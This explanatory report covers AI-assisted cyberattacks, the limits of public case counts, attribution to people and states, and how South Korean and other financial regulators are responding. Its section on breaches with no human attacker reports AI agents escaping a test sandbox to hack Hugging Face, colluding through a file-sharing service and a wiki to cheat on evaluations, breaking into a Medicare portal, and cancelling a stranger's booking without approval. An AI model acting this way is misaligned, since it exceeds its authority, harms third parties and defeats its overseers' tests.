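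Genians' work on Kimsuky shows how little outsiders may learn about privately run models. After months of studying a server used by the group, the company found traces of three programs for running models locally. One program had left files that it creates when first started, so someone had run it. Another had left a database of the kind it creates when a user connects documents to a model. These traces don't show what anyone asked the models. Genians concluded that the group was still learning and experimenting, and had no evidence that it was training its own models.

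cyberwarrior76 argues in the newsletter article *THE OFFLINE TURN* that most of what the security industry knows about attackers' use of AI comes from model developers' logs. If that is right, public knowledge is weakest where attackers use open-weight models privately.

### Which cases become public

Most of the best-documented cases became public because an attacker was careless or a developer decided to publish. The South Korean attacker and CyberCartel left files or servers exposed, as did the operator of exploit_agent and the attackers in the campaign against Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Pasquini and colleagues cite another example, from July 2026, when researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent from logs that an attacker had exposed by mistake.

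Careless attackers may not be typical. If skilled attackers protect their own servers better, their use of AI is less likely to be discovered, and beginners will be overrepresented in the public cases. This could exaggerate the role of AI in turning novices into capable hackers.

The number of known cases involving a model also depends on how much its developer discloses. Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of misuse, so Claude may appear in more cases than a model that attackers use just as often but whose developer discloses little. Reports that confuse Claude Code with Claude add to Claude's count.

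Attacks can also become public long after they happen. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (CNA, 2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure on 10 September 2026 covered misuse over the previous eight months. A count of public cases made in August could therefore have missed an attack from the winter, and counts for the most recent months will usually be too low.

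Databases built from news reports have further problems. *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cyberattacks in South Korea* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, gives a 19.5 percent rise in the country's cyber incidents in the first half of the year. The monitor classified the entry based on an article that said attackers were using generative AI. But the percentage covers all cyber incidents, so it doesn't show how many involved AI. The entry also describes a national trend, so counting it as one attack would be a mistake.

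The number of public cases can therefore be a poor guide to the trend. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks one year and 2 percent become public, which gives 20 cases. If the number of attacks doubles the next year but only 1 percent become public, there will still be 20 cases. And if a large developer starts publishing everything it finds, the count could jump even as the number of attacks falls.

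## Can an AI-assisted attack be traced to a person or a state?

Investigators in the South Korean case found the attacker's servers within days of the first disclosure, but as of early December 2026 the authorities do not appear to have named a suspect or announced an arrest. Finding the machines behind an attack is often much easier than finding the person who used them, and proving that a government ordered the attack is harder still.

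### From machines to a sponsor

To attribute an attack, investigators usually start with a network address from a victim's logs, or a server that controls known malware, and look for other machines connected with it. In the campaign against government and financial networks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, researchers began with servers controlling an intrusion tool called TencShell. These servers led them to an open folder that held victims' source code, attack scripts and logs (*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek*, 2026).

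Investigators then try to work out who was using the machines. Their clues include the accounts people register, how they pay for servers, the language they write in and the hours they work. Showing that somebody else ordered or paid for the attack often takes evidence from intercepted messages or informants, which governments rarely make public.

Tracing an attack from machines to a person and then to a state can take a lot of work, as a bank theft from before the current AI models shows. In February 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In September 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer over this and other attacks. The FBI had obtained about 100 search warrants, covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. It linked the programmer to the hacking through accounts that overlapped with the programmer's work accounts, and to the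 North Korean state through the programmer's employer, which it described as a government front.

Analysts attach a confidence level to judgements of this kind. US intelligence agencies explained their levels in a January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or sufficiently corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence means the information is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful credibility. Analysts can disagree about the level. In that assessment, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

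In US intelligence standards, "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, and a separate confidence level describes how solid the basis for that estimate is. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker in the South Korean case was "likely" a Chinese speaker. Private firms do not have to follow the government's definitions, so readers can only assume that CrowdStrike meant something similar.

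### The search for the South Korean attacker

The evidence gets weaker at each step from the attacks towards a named person. The grades in the table are rough.

| Link | Published evidence | Main doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the attacks to the servers | A shared network address, and files listing the targets | It covers only the attacks CrowdStrike examined | Strong |
| From the servers to a Chinese speaker | Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX | Anyone could download ARTEX, and an attacker can fake a language | Moderate |
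| To a profit motive | Questions about where to sell Korean data | The records showed no specific plan to profit | Moderate |
| To one man in Guangdong | Personal details in a request for a CV | The ages conflict, and the details may be false or someone else's | Weak |
| To a government | None | – | None |

The prompts are better evidence of the attacker's language than ARTEX is. A person typing instructions in a private session has little reason to use a foreign language, unless they expect investigators to read them. CrowdStrike found the prompts because the attacker had left folders open, which looks like carelessness, although someone planting false clues would want it to look that way. Even if the attacker does speak Chinese, they could be from many countries, since people also speak it in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere.

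CrowdStrike's two stated reasons, the tool and the language of the prompts, have little to do with money. The Korea Times explains that the evidence for a profit motive is in what the attacker asked. However, according to Bot Mutiny, BleepingComputer reported that the attacker's records contained no specific plan to make money. Both accounts could be true if the attacker stole the data first and thought about buyers later. The attacker may also only have been curious about what the data was worth. If investigators could connect the attacker to the 1 billion won stolen from smaller firms, the motive would be much less in doubt.

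The personal details came from a session in which the user asked for a security researcher's CV. According to Lee, the user first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later gave an age of 26. The user also gave a university and a home in Guangdong, a province in southern China.

Press accounts differ on how far CrowdStrike trusted these details. A Reuters story republished by Claims Journal reports that the company thought they probably belonged to the attacker. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, writes that the company could not firmly link them to the attacker. CrowdStrike may well have meant both, but its moderate-confidence judgement covered only language and motive, so headlines about a 26-year-old in China relied on the weakest of its findings.

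A CV is poor evidence of someone's age and education because people lie on CVs. A 19-year-old might add seven years to look more experienced. The details could also belong to a friend, or to an identity invented for finding work online. Reuters rang a phone number that CrowdStrike had published, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. He would probably have said the same whether he was guilty or innocent, and if he is innocent, publishing the number could harm him.

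An attribution also becomes less certain with each uncertain step it depends on. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 95 percent chance that the person using the server carried out the attacks, a 70 percent chance that the CV was meant to describe that person, and a 60 percent chance that such a CV was accurate. The chance that the CV correctly describes the attacker is then only about 40 percent, although each step is more likely than not.

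The network addresses have been less useful, since most of the 28 that police had identified only hid the attacker. Smalley reports that financial authorities had counted 33 two days earlier, but the two bodies may have counted different things. Police were still considering whether an organised group was responsible. CrowdStrike's evidence does not rule that out, because several people can share a server.

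Companies in several places may hold better evidence. The attacker's main server was in Hong Kong, and whoever rented it out may know who paid. The reseller that probably supplied access to DeepSeek may have a customer's name, and Anthropic and xAI may have account records in the United States. To get this evidence, South Korean police generally need these companies or their governments to cooperate. If the attacker is in China, the police would also need China's help to make an arrest.

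China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposed hacking. It would probably have said this whether or not it knew anything, so the reply is weak evidence either way. Nobody has published evidence that any government took part in the attacks.

### How AI weakens the usual clues

Analysts have often linked attacks through software that only one group used. In May 2017 a Google researcher noticed that WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, shared code with earlier malware from the North Korean group Lazarus, and this became part of the case against North Korea. The method works less well if attackers have a model write new code for each attack, or if they all download the same harness. The espionage group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA also combined ARTEX with DeepSeek, so finding the two together on a server is not enough to show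 whether the attacker is an espionage group or a criminal one.

Attackers' writing also reveals less about who they are. Clumsy phrases in a phishing email used to suggest the writer's first language. Genians reported that Kimsuky documents suspected of being AI-made used natural language and formats close to those of real business papers. A fluent email is now weaker evidence of a native speaker, because the sender may have used a model.

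Programmers also have habits, such as favouring certain variable names, reusing old functions and repeating the same mistakes. When a model writes the code, most of these patterns come from the model. An analyst who compares two programs may then find only that both attackers used the same model, and the users of one model can range from large companies to teenagers.

Unusual skill or scale once suggested that a well-funded group was behind an attack. Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI "allows one human to target many customers in a very short period of time", and by his account this happened in South Korea. Analysts also sometimes guess an attacker's time zone from when commands arrive, but this is now less reliable because an AI agent can keep sending them while its user is asleep.

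Attackers planted false clues long before they had AI. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang made their malware resemble that of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An attacker can now have a model write code comments in Korean, Russian or Farsi without knowing the language. The language of the comments is therefore a weaker clue to the attacker's origin than the language of the attacker's private instructions to the model.

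### The clues that AI adds

An attacker has to tell an AI agent what to do, so if the session record survives, investigators can read the attacker's plans in the attacker's own words. Ordinary hacking tools seldom record this. Investigators can also see when the person was at the keyboard, even if the agent kept working afterwards. Because people use one assistant for many purposes, the record may also include requests unrelated to the attack. One such request, the South Korean attacker's request for a CV, produced the only published clue to a particular person.

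Developers and resellers may also hold a customer's email address, payment method and the network addresses the customer logged in from. The FBI relied on similar records from email and social media companies in its case over the Bangladesh theft, and AI accounts give investigators more of them. A developer can also see when one account is attacking several organisations that have no contact with one another.

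These clues help most against careless attackers. More careful ones can use stolen accounts or run open-weight models privately, which leaves investigators much less to follow. Over time, AI could therefore widen the gap between attackers who are easy to identify and those who are almost impossible to identify.

### Why a Chinese tool does not mean a Chinese attacker

A tool's country of origin does not establish the attacker's nationality. The South Korean attacker used both Chinese and American tools. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 used an American model, as did the Russian spies in the company's 2026 report. Attackers have other reasons to choose a model, such as its price or how often it refuses their requests.

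A tool's origin can still be a small clue to the attacker's language, because people prefer software whose instructions they can read. If Chinese-speaking attackers were three times as likely as others to choose ARTEX, finding it would triple the odds that the attacker spoke Chinese. But it would hardly change the odds that the Chinese government was involved, since private criminals could download ARTEX too. Its developer could not control who downloaded it, and had warned on the project's page against using it to test live systems.

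Even the contents of an attacker's own computer may not settle the attacker's nationality. In 2025 two hackers published files from the workstation of someone who had been spying on South Korean government agencies, under the title "APT Down: the North Korea Files". DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) attributed the files to a North Korean-affiliated actor who mixed in Chinese-language tools and infrastructure. The South Korean security company AhnLab, which had access to much the same material, argued in a post listed in its *Larva-25010* that the attacker was probably Chinese and did not speak Korean. The files from the South Korean bank attacks are similar evidence, so there is good reason to treat the judgement about language as provisional.

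### What makes a state responsible

Identifying a hacker's country is not enough to hold its government responsible. The main statement of the law is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles require that the conduct be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations.

Conduct is generally attributable in three situations:

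- The state's own bodies, such as its army or intelligence services, carried it out.
- Private people carried it out on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own.

A state is responsible for its own officials even if they exceed their orders, so the suspected link between the attacks on US water systems and Iran's Revolutionary Guard would matter legally if the United States could prove it. The test for private hackers is stricter. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their violations of humanitarian law. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal proposed a looser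 test of "overall control" for organised groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected it as a test of state responsibility in 2007.

By this standard, a government that merely tolerates criminal hackers, or buys stolen data from them afterwards, has probably not made the hacking its own. But it may have broken a different rule, which the court stated in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this rule binds them in cyberspace. If it applies, a state that knows of a serious attack from its territory and could stop it may be responsible for failing to act.

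Even if the man in Guangdong existed and had attacked the banks, China would not be responsible for the thefts merely because he was Chinese, lived in China and used Chinese software. South Korea would have to show that Chinese officials had instructed or controlled him. It could make a narrower complaint if it had told China about a continuing attack and China had refused to act.

It can also be hard to prove that a state broke an obligation, because international law has no general ban on espionage and states disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty. There is no fixed standard of proof, although the court expects stronger evidence for graver charges. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government, and that states should substantiate their accusations. Most public attributions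 are political statements, which governments can make without going to court.

### Breaches with no human attacker

In 2026 some investigations led to a company that had not intended to attack anybody. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped the closed environment of a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Scientific American, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that Hugging Face had noticed an intrusion by an autonomous agent. OpenAI's disclosure then established whose agent it was and what it had been doing.

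Fortune (2026) reports that the agents involved used a file-sharing service as a message board to coordinate cheating on the test. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to exchange tips for cheating on evaluations. An investigator who had only the victims' evidence might reasonably suspect a group of human hackers.

The Australian breach began when an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

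OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs from its agents' training and evaluation. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to personal information.

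Australia could easily attribute the breach because the developer had admitted to it. Australia does not seem to have discovered it independently. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told SBS News that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening. If an agent ran on an open-weight model, there might be no company with records to search.

The law of state responsibility offers Australia little help, since OpenAI is a private company and there is no sign that the US government instructed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts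 Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. That explanation is plausible, because Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. Whoever asked the agent to research medical spending presumably did neither, and the law does not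 treat the agent as a person.

The government's review recommended considering a new offence to close this gap. A company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. Home affairs minister Tony Burke compared an AI system to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". By this reasoning, a company that releases or runs a dangerous system without enough care is at fault even if nobody there wanted the harm.

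Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. A company that ran an agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards might not have taken reasonable steps, but a court would probably also consider what the company knew about such agents in June. An offence of failing to prevent harm might not cover the slow disclosure, which was one of the government's main complaints, but a separate duty to report incidents would. Albanese did not directly answer whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. Walsh wants executives to be personally liable because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to affect them.

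Responsibility is less clear when one organisation develops a model and another runs it. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents took unauthorised actions, some of them aimed at real people, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the institute set up the tests and is part of the British state, a foreign victim might have a stronger argument for state responsibility than Australia has over the Medicare portal, although no international court seems to have ruled on conduct by an AI agent.

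A private customer can be in the same position. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant discovered it could cancel other users' places and removed a stranger from the list. Australia's electronic intelligence agency, ASD (2026), noted that the man had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not undo it. The man had set the goal, a company had presumably built the model, and the booking system's makers had left the flaw. The proposed offence would apply only to the company that developed the model.

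## How are banks and financial regulators responding?

South Korean banks responded to the autumn 2026 attacks by raising their security budgets and using AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Regulators ordered inspections and proposed tougher rules, but most of these had not taken effect by early December. Authorities elsewhere had security rules in place before the attacks and responded mainly with warnings and statements.

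### Budgets and inspections in South Korea

KB Kookmin Bank intends to raise its information security spending by at least 16 percent in 2027, from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion, according to Park. Woori Bank is considering spending over 20 percent more on security systems and hiring at least 10 percent more specialists. Shinhan promised a budget at the highest level in the industry but gave no figure.

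*AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in 2025. All three still lost customer data. The totals do not show how much went to the supporting systems where the intruders got in. If KB Kookmin spends all of its extra money on its core system, that spending may do little to stop similar attacks.

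Smaller firms have far fewer resources. The lawmaker Park Min-kyu told parliament that savings banks have about six security staff on average, according to *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (도, 2026). Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness, so a team of six has hardly anyone left for other work. Park proposed a shared AI defence system for small firms. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the Financial Services Commission (FSC), replied only that he would look into it.

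Lee Eog-weon also admitted that the response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas (Lee). After the October self-assessment, in which almost a quarter of firms fell short, the FSC announced security checks at 580 firms by the end of November, according to The Korea Times. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) said it would use all its IT specialists to verify checks of firms' outward-facing systems (성, 2026, *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진*). If inspectors test the systems themselves, the results should be more reliable than October's.

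Regulators also shared information about the attacks with around 500 firms, according to *AI 파고든 금융권 '약한 고리'* (임 and 성, 2026). This can help when an attacker uses the same network address against several firms, as happened in October. It helps less once the attacker switches to a new address, which is cheap and quick.

The FSC warned customers about scams by phone and text message. Hwang Sung-ho of Nord Security, which sells security software, told Park that a phone number becomes much more useful to criminals when they can link it to someone's income or loan limit. For example, a caller who knows that a customer can borrow 50 million won can pose as the bank and offer a loan of that size. Customers can protect themselves by hanging up and ringing the bank's published number, but they will have to keep doing this for years because nobody can take the leaked data back.

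### Proposed rules and fines

On 18 November the FSC gave notice of a change to its electronic finance rules, which it hopes to bring into force in the first quarter of 2027. Firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 regular employees would have to check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, and every firm covered by the Electronic Financial Transactions Act would have to find and list all its IT assets (류, 2026, *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*).

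The list may help more than the extra check. A bank cannot fix an old loan enquiry page it has forgotten about, and the attackers looked for neglected systems like this. Two checks a year still leave gaps of up to six months, while Rapid7 found that attackers took an average of three days to start exploiting serious flaws. Firms would need to search continuously to keep up.

The FSS also wants much larger fines. On 3 November its governor, Lee Chan-jin, backed an amendment to the same act that would allow fines of up to 3 percent of revenue when a breach results from poor basic controls or a neglected vulnerability. A bank with revenue of 10 trillion won could then face a fine of 300 billion won, about three times KB Kookmin's planned security budget. The amendment needs parliament's approval. 성 reports that until then the FSS may vary firms' supervision fees to encourage them to invest in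 security.

Regulators have also promised to hold chief executives and boards responsible for serious failures. The Investor reports that the FSC wants to give firms' chief information security officers more authority and require firms to tell consumers more. The FSC also plans a Digital Financial Safety Act to close gaps in oversight.

One such gap is that the Electronic Financial Transactions Act does not cover every firm that attackers have hit. The FSS said cryptocurrency businesses and online investment firms are among those the Act does not cover. Four of the 16 victims that regulators listed in October belong to these groups, so the proposed asset lists and fines might not have applied to them.

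Experts disagree about whether punishment will work. In Lee (2026), *Fines won't fix problem*, Lim Jong-in argues that companies cannot manage these threats alone and fines and stricter rules will not be enough. He wants the president's office to lead a task force that includes the intelligence service and the science and industry ministries. But Kim Hwan-guk of Kookmin University thinks automated tools quickly found weak spots that firms had overlooked. He told 임 and 성 that it would be a mistake to think AI had overwhelmed otherwise sound defences.

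Lim is probably right that a small lender cannot defend itself against every attack. His objection is weaker against this amendment, which targets firms that neglect basic security. The amendment's effect will depend largely on how regulators define neglect. If they treat every successful attack as proof of neglect, firms will have a reason to hide breaches.

### Network separation

Since 2013 South Korea has required financial firms to keep their internal systems separate from the internet. The government introduced this rule, called network separation, after a cyberattack paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters. An employee might read outside email on one computer and look up customer accounts on another. If a malicious attachment infects the first computer, the attacker has no direct route to the accounts.

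The rule also blocks some defensive tools. The most capable AI models run on their developers' servers, so a bank must send its source code over the internet to have one check it. A cloud service that watches for intruders needs a continuous supply of the bank's internal records and has to send warnings back. The bank generally can't make these connections under network separation without an exemption, even if it trusts the supplier.

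The FSC began to relax the rule months before the attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Firms may use cloud-based office software on internal networks, with security conditions | Binding rule, in force |
| May–June | About 10 large firms may use outside AI for security work | One-year exemptions |
| September | The FSC offers 15 more exemptions, with 75 firms eligible | One-year exemptions |
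| 5 November | The FSC proposes a permanent exemption for security work and a task force on replacing network separation altogether | Plan; the task force is to report by the first quarter of 2027 |
| 1 December | The FSC says it will free firms with strong security from the rule | Plan |

The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) describes the April change, which covered administrative and back-office work. For security work, the commission instead issued "no-action letters", in which it promises not to penalise firms for departing from the network separation rules. The commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) limited the first letters to firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff, and only 49 qualified.

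The lawmaker Park Min-kyu said in October that only 20 of those 49 firms had applied. He thought firms were reluctant to pay for an AI security system when the exemption lasted one year, with no provision for extending it. *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026) reports that the FSC now plans to make the exemption for security work permanent, which would remove that objection.

The attacks made regulators more eager to ease the rule but also seem to have made them more cautious. 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*, accused them of repeatedly changing direction in the week after the first disclosures. Regulators had planned to provisionally select the second-round firms on 7 October, but Park (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, wrote a month later that selection was still "due to begin soon".

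Network separation could not have kept the intruders out of the systems they reached, because brokers and employees needed outside access to those systems, but it may have stopped the intruders from going further. None of the big banks reported a breach of its core system, as would be expected if separation had worked, but none has published evidence that separation was the reason.

Easing the rule carries risks. Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University warned that every new connection to an outside system gives hackers another opportunity to break in. Outside suppliers could also become targets, because if an AI company holds a bank's source code and a list of its unfixed flaws, someone who breaks into the company could use them to attack the bank.

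A bank can get some of the benefit while keeping the separation. It can test its public web pages from the internet, as an attacker would, without connecting its internal network to anything. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks, which may be good enough for much of the work. But the bank would need the hardware and staff to run one, and few savings banks have either.

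Hwang suggests different levels of separation depending on how important the systems and data are. This looks like the best compromise, because a bank could let an outside model read the code of its loan enquiry page while keeping account systems closed to it. The task force is considering basing protection on the importance of the data and using "zero trust", in which a system checks a user's identity and rights at every access instead of trusting anyone already inside.

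The December plan also covers services in which AI agents carry out transactions for customers, according to *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026). Regulators want standards for proving an agent's identity and what its user has authorised it to do. Without such standards, a bank may be unable to tell a customer's agent from an attacker's.

### What AI-based defence does

Banks use AI for defence mainly to find flaws, sort through warnings and respond to attacks. They have published the most results on finding flaws. The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (2026) reports that Woori's parent company launched Xint, an AI penetration-testing platform, in May. The company said Xint had cut the time for an assessment from about two weeks to less than 12 hours and had found vulnerabilities that earlier tests missed.

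The faster test lets Woori check a system after every change instead of a few times a year. But the company did not say how many flaws Xint had found, how serious they were, or how many of its reports were false alarms. Woori lost no data in the autumn attacks, though this is weak evidence that Xint works, since Woori's chief executive thought the bank had been lucky.

도 (2026), in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, reports that the models in the FSC's first trial analysed millions of lines of source code within hours, and found flaws quickly and consistently whatever the skill of the staff using them. That consistency could matter most to small firms, but the firms in the trial were large, and the report doesn't give the number of flaws found or fixed.

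Shinhan had been using generative AI for penetration tests since June, but an intruder still got past the login check on its loan agents' service in September. Either the tests did not cover that service, they missed the flaw, or Shinhan knew about the flaw and had not fixed it in time. If the tests did not cover the service, a more complete list of its systems would help the bank more than a better model.

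A bank remains exposed to a known flaw until somebody fixes it, but the fix can break a working service. A manager who expects a penalty for a ten-minute outage may therefore delay the fix. To change this incentive, the FSC has offered to reduce or waive penalties for minor errors caused by security patches if the firm restores the service promptly and protects its customers.

The second use of AI is sorting warnings. Monitoring software may flag a login from a new country, a large download and a failed password as three separate events. A model can link them to the same account and move them to the top of an analyst's list. But it may also rank a real attack near the bottom, where nobody looks, so a bank should still have people check a random sample of the low-ranked warnings.

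The most contentious use of AI is responding to attacks automatically. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University told 임 and 성 that people may be too slow to decide whether to block each attack when AI is used to attack many systems at once. Hana Bank is developing systems that respond in real time to attacks on its devices and servers. KB Kookmin's in-house hackers are testing how well such defences work against different AI-driven attacks. Neither bank has published error rates for these defences.

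Those rates matter because even an accurate system can stop many legitimate payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank handles a million payments a day and 100 are fraudulent. A system that stops 95 percent of the fraudulent payments and 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones will stop 95 thefts and delay about 1,000 legitimate payments. If a theft costs 5 million won on average and a wrongly delayed payment costs 100,000 won, the system prevents losses of 475 million won a day at a cost of 100 million. It is worth having on these numbers, but some customers could be unable to pay their rent on time.

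Shutting down the payment system by mistake affects everyone and does far more harm than cutting off one employee's laptop. Shinhan's Vietnamese subsidiary shut down its banking systems after a hacking attempt in November and then found no leak. That may still have been the right decision given what it knew at the time. A sensible bank would let software take small, reversible steps at once, such as holding a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, and leave larger steps to staff on duty day and night.

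### Measures in other countries

The binding measures in the table are all older than the autumn attacks, and none of them is specific to AI.

| Place | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Banks must report serious incidents within 36 hours | Binding rule |
| United States | Guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, which leaves out generative AI and agents | Guidance |
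| United Kingdom | Joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience, May 2026 | Statement of expectations |
| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 | Binding law |
| Euro area | The European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix AI-related security gaps by 31 October 2026 | Supervisory demand |
| India | Organisations must report serious incidents to CERT-In within six hours | Binding rule |
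| Singapore | Banks must notify the central bank within one hour of discovering a serious incident | Binding rule |

American officials acted early but informally. On 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos model and others like it, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Such a warning may change what bank chief executives worry about, but it does not oblige them to act.

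During the year, federal bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model when it lends money or looks for money laundering. They left out generative AI and agents, although the OCC, which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. The supervisors' omission leaves banks with less guidance on deploying their own agents, but banks must still defend themselves against other people's agents.

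A spring report from a US bank supervisor, summarised by Orrick (2026), gave conventional advice. It said banks would be better protected against AI-assisted attacks if they required a second login check, installed patches promptly and used AI tools to monitor for vulnerabilities. The first two measures would also have helped against many of the attacks investigators have documented.

Policymakers disagree over how hard supervisors should press banks to do this. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said in September that boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism. She warned that these policies could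 obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She has a point where a bank has ignored known flaws, because an examiner may see the problem before an attacker does.

American banks complain that their regulators can be hacked too. Examiners collect documents that may describe a bank's weaknesses in detail. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) says that examiners may now review the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. Regulators also promised to tell banks within 72 hours about data breaches at the agencies, but *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) notes that nobody can enforce the memo containing this promise.

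In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury published a joint statement on 15 May telling firms to be able to prevent, detect, contain and recover from faster AI-driven attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the text on the FCA website, the three institutions claim that the best models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, faster and at lower cost. This claim went further than AISI's published tests at the time, which had shown success only against small, weakly defended networks. AISI's December results on a hardened network make the claim easier to defend.

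Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB's July demand, which set a deadline, also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and can impose requirements on individual banks, so its demands carry more weight than a general statement.

It can also rely on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires a financial firm to notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Large firms must also hire testers to imitate real attackers, usually at least once every three years. AI has made that interval look long, although the law lets regulators ask for more frequent tests.

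Short reporting deadlines mostly protect other banks. By the time a victim has filed a report, a fast intruder may have left with the data, but regulators can still warn other firms before the same attacker reaches them. The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. The American deadline starts when the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred, so a bank that takes a week to reach that conclusion may still report on time.

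Indian agencies have supplemented the country's six-hour rule with a series of warnings about AI-assisted payment theft. Singapore's central bank also requires banks to be able to restore a critical system within four hours of a disruption. That requirement helps against sabotage, but it does not help customers whose data an intruder has copied.

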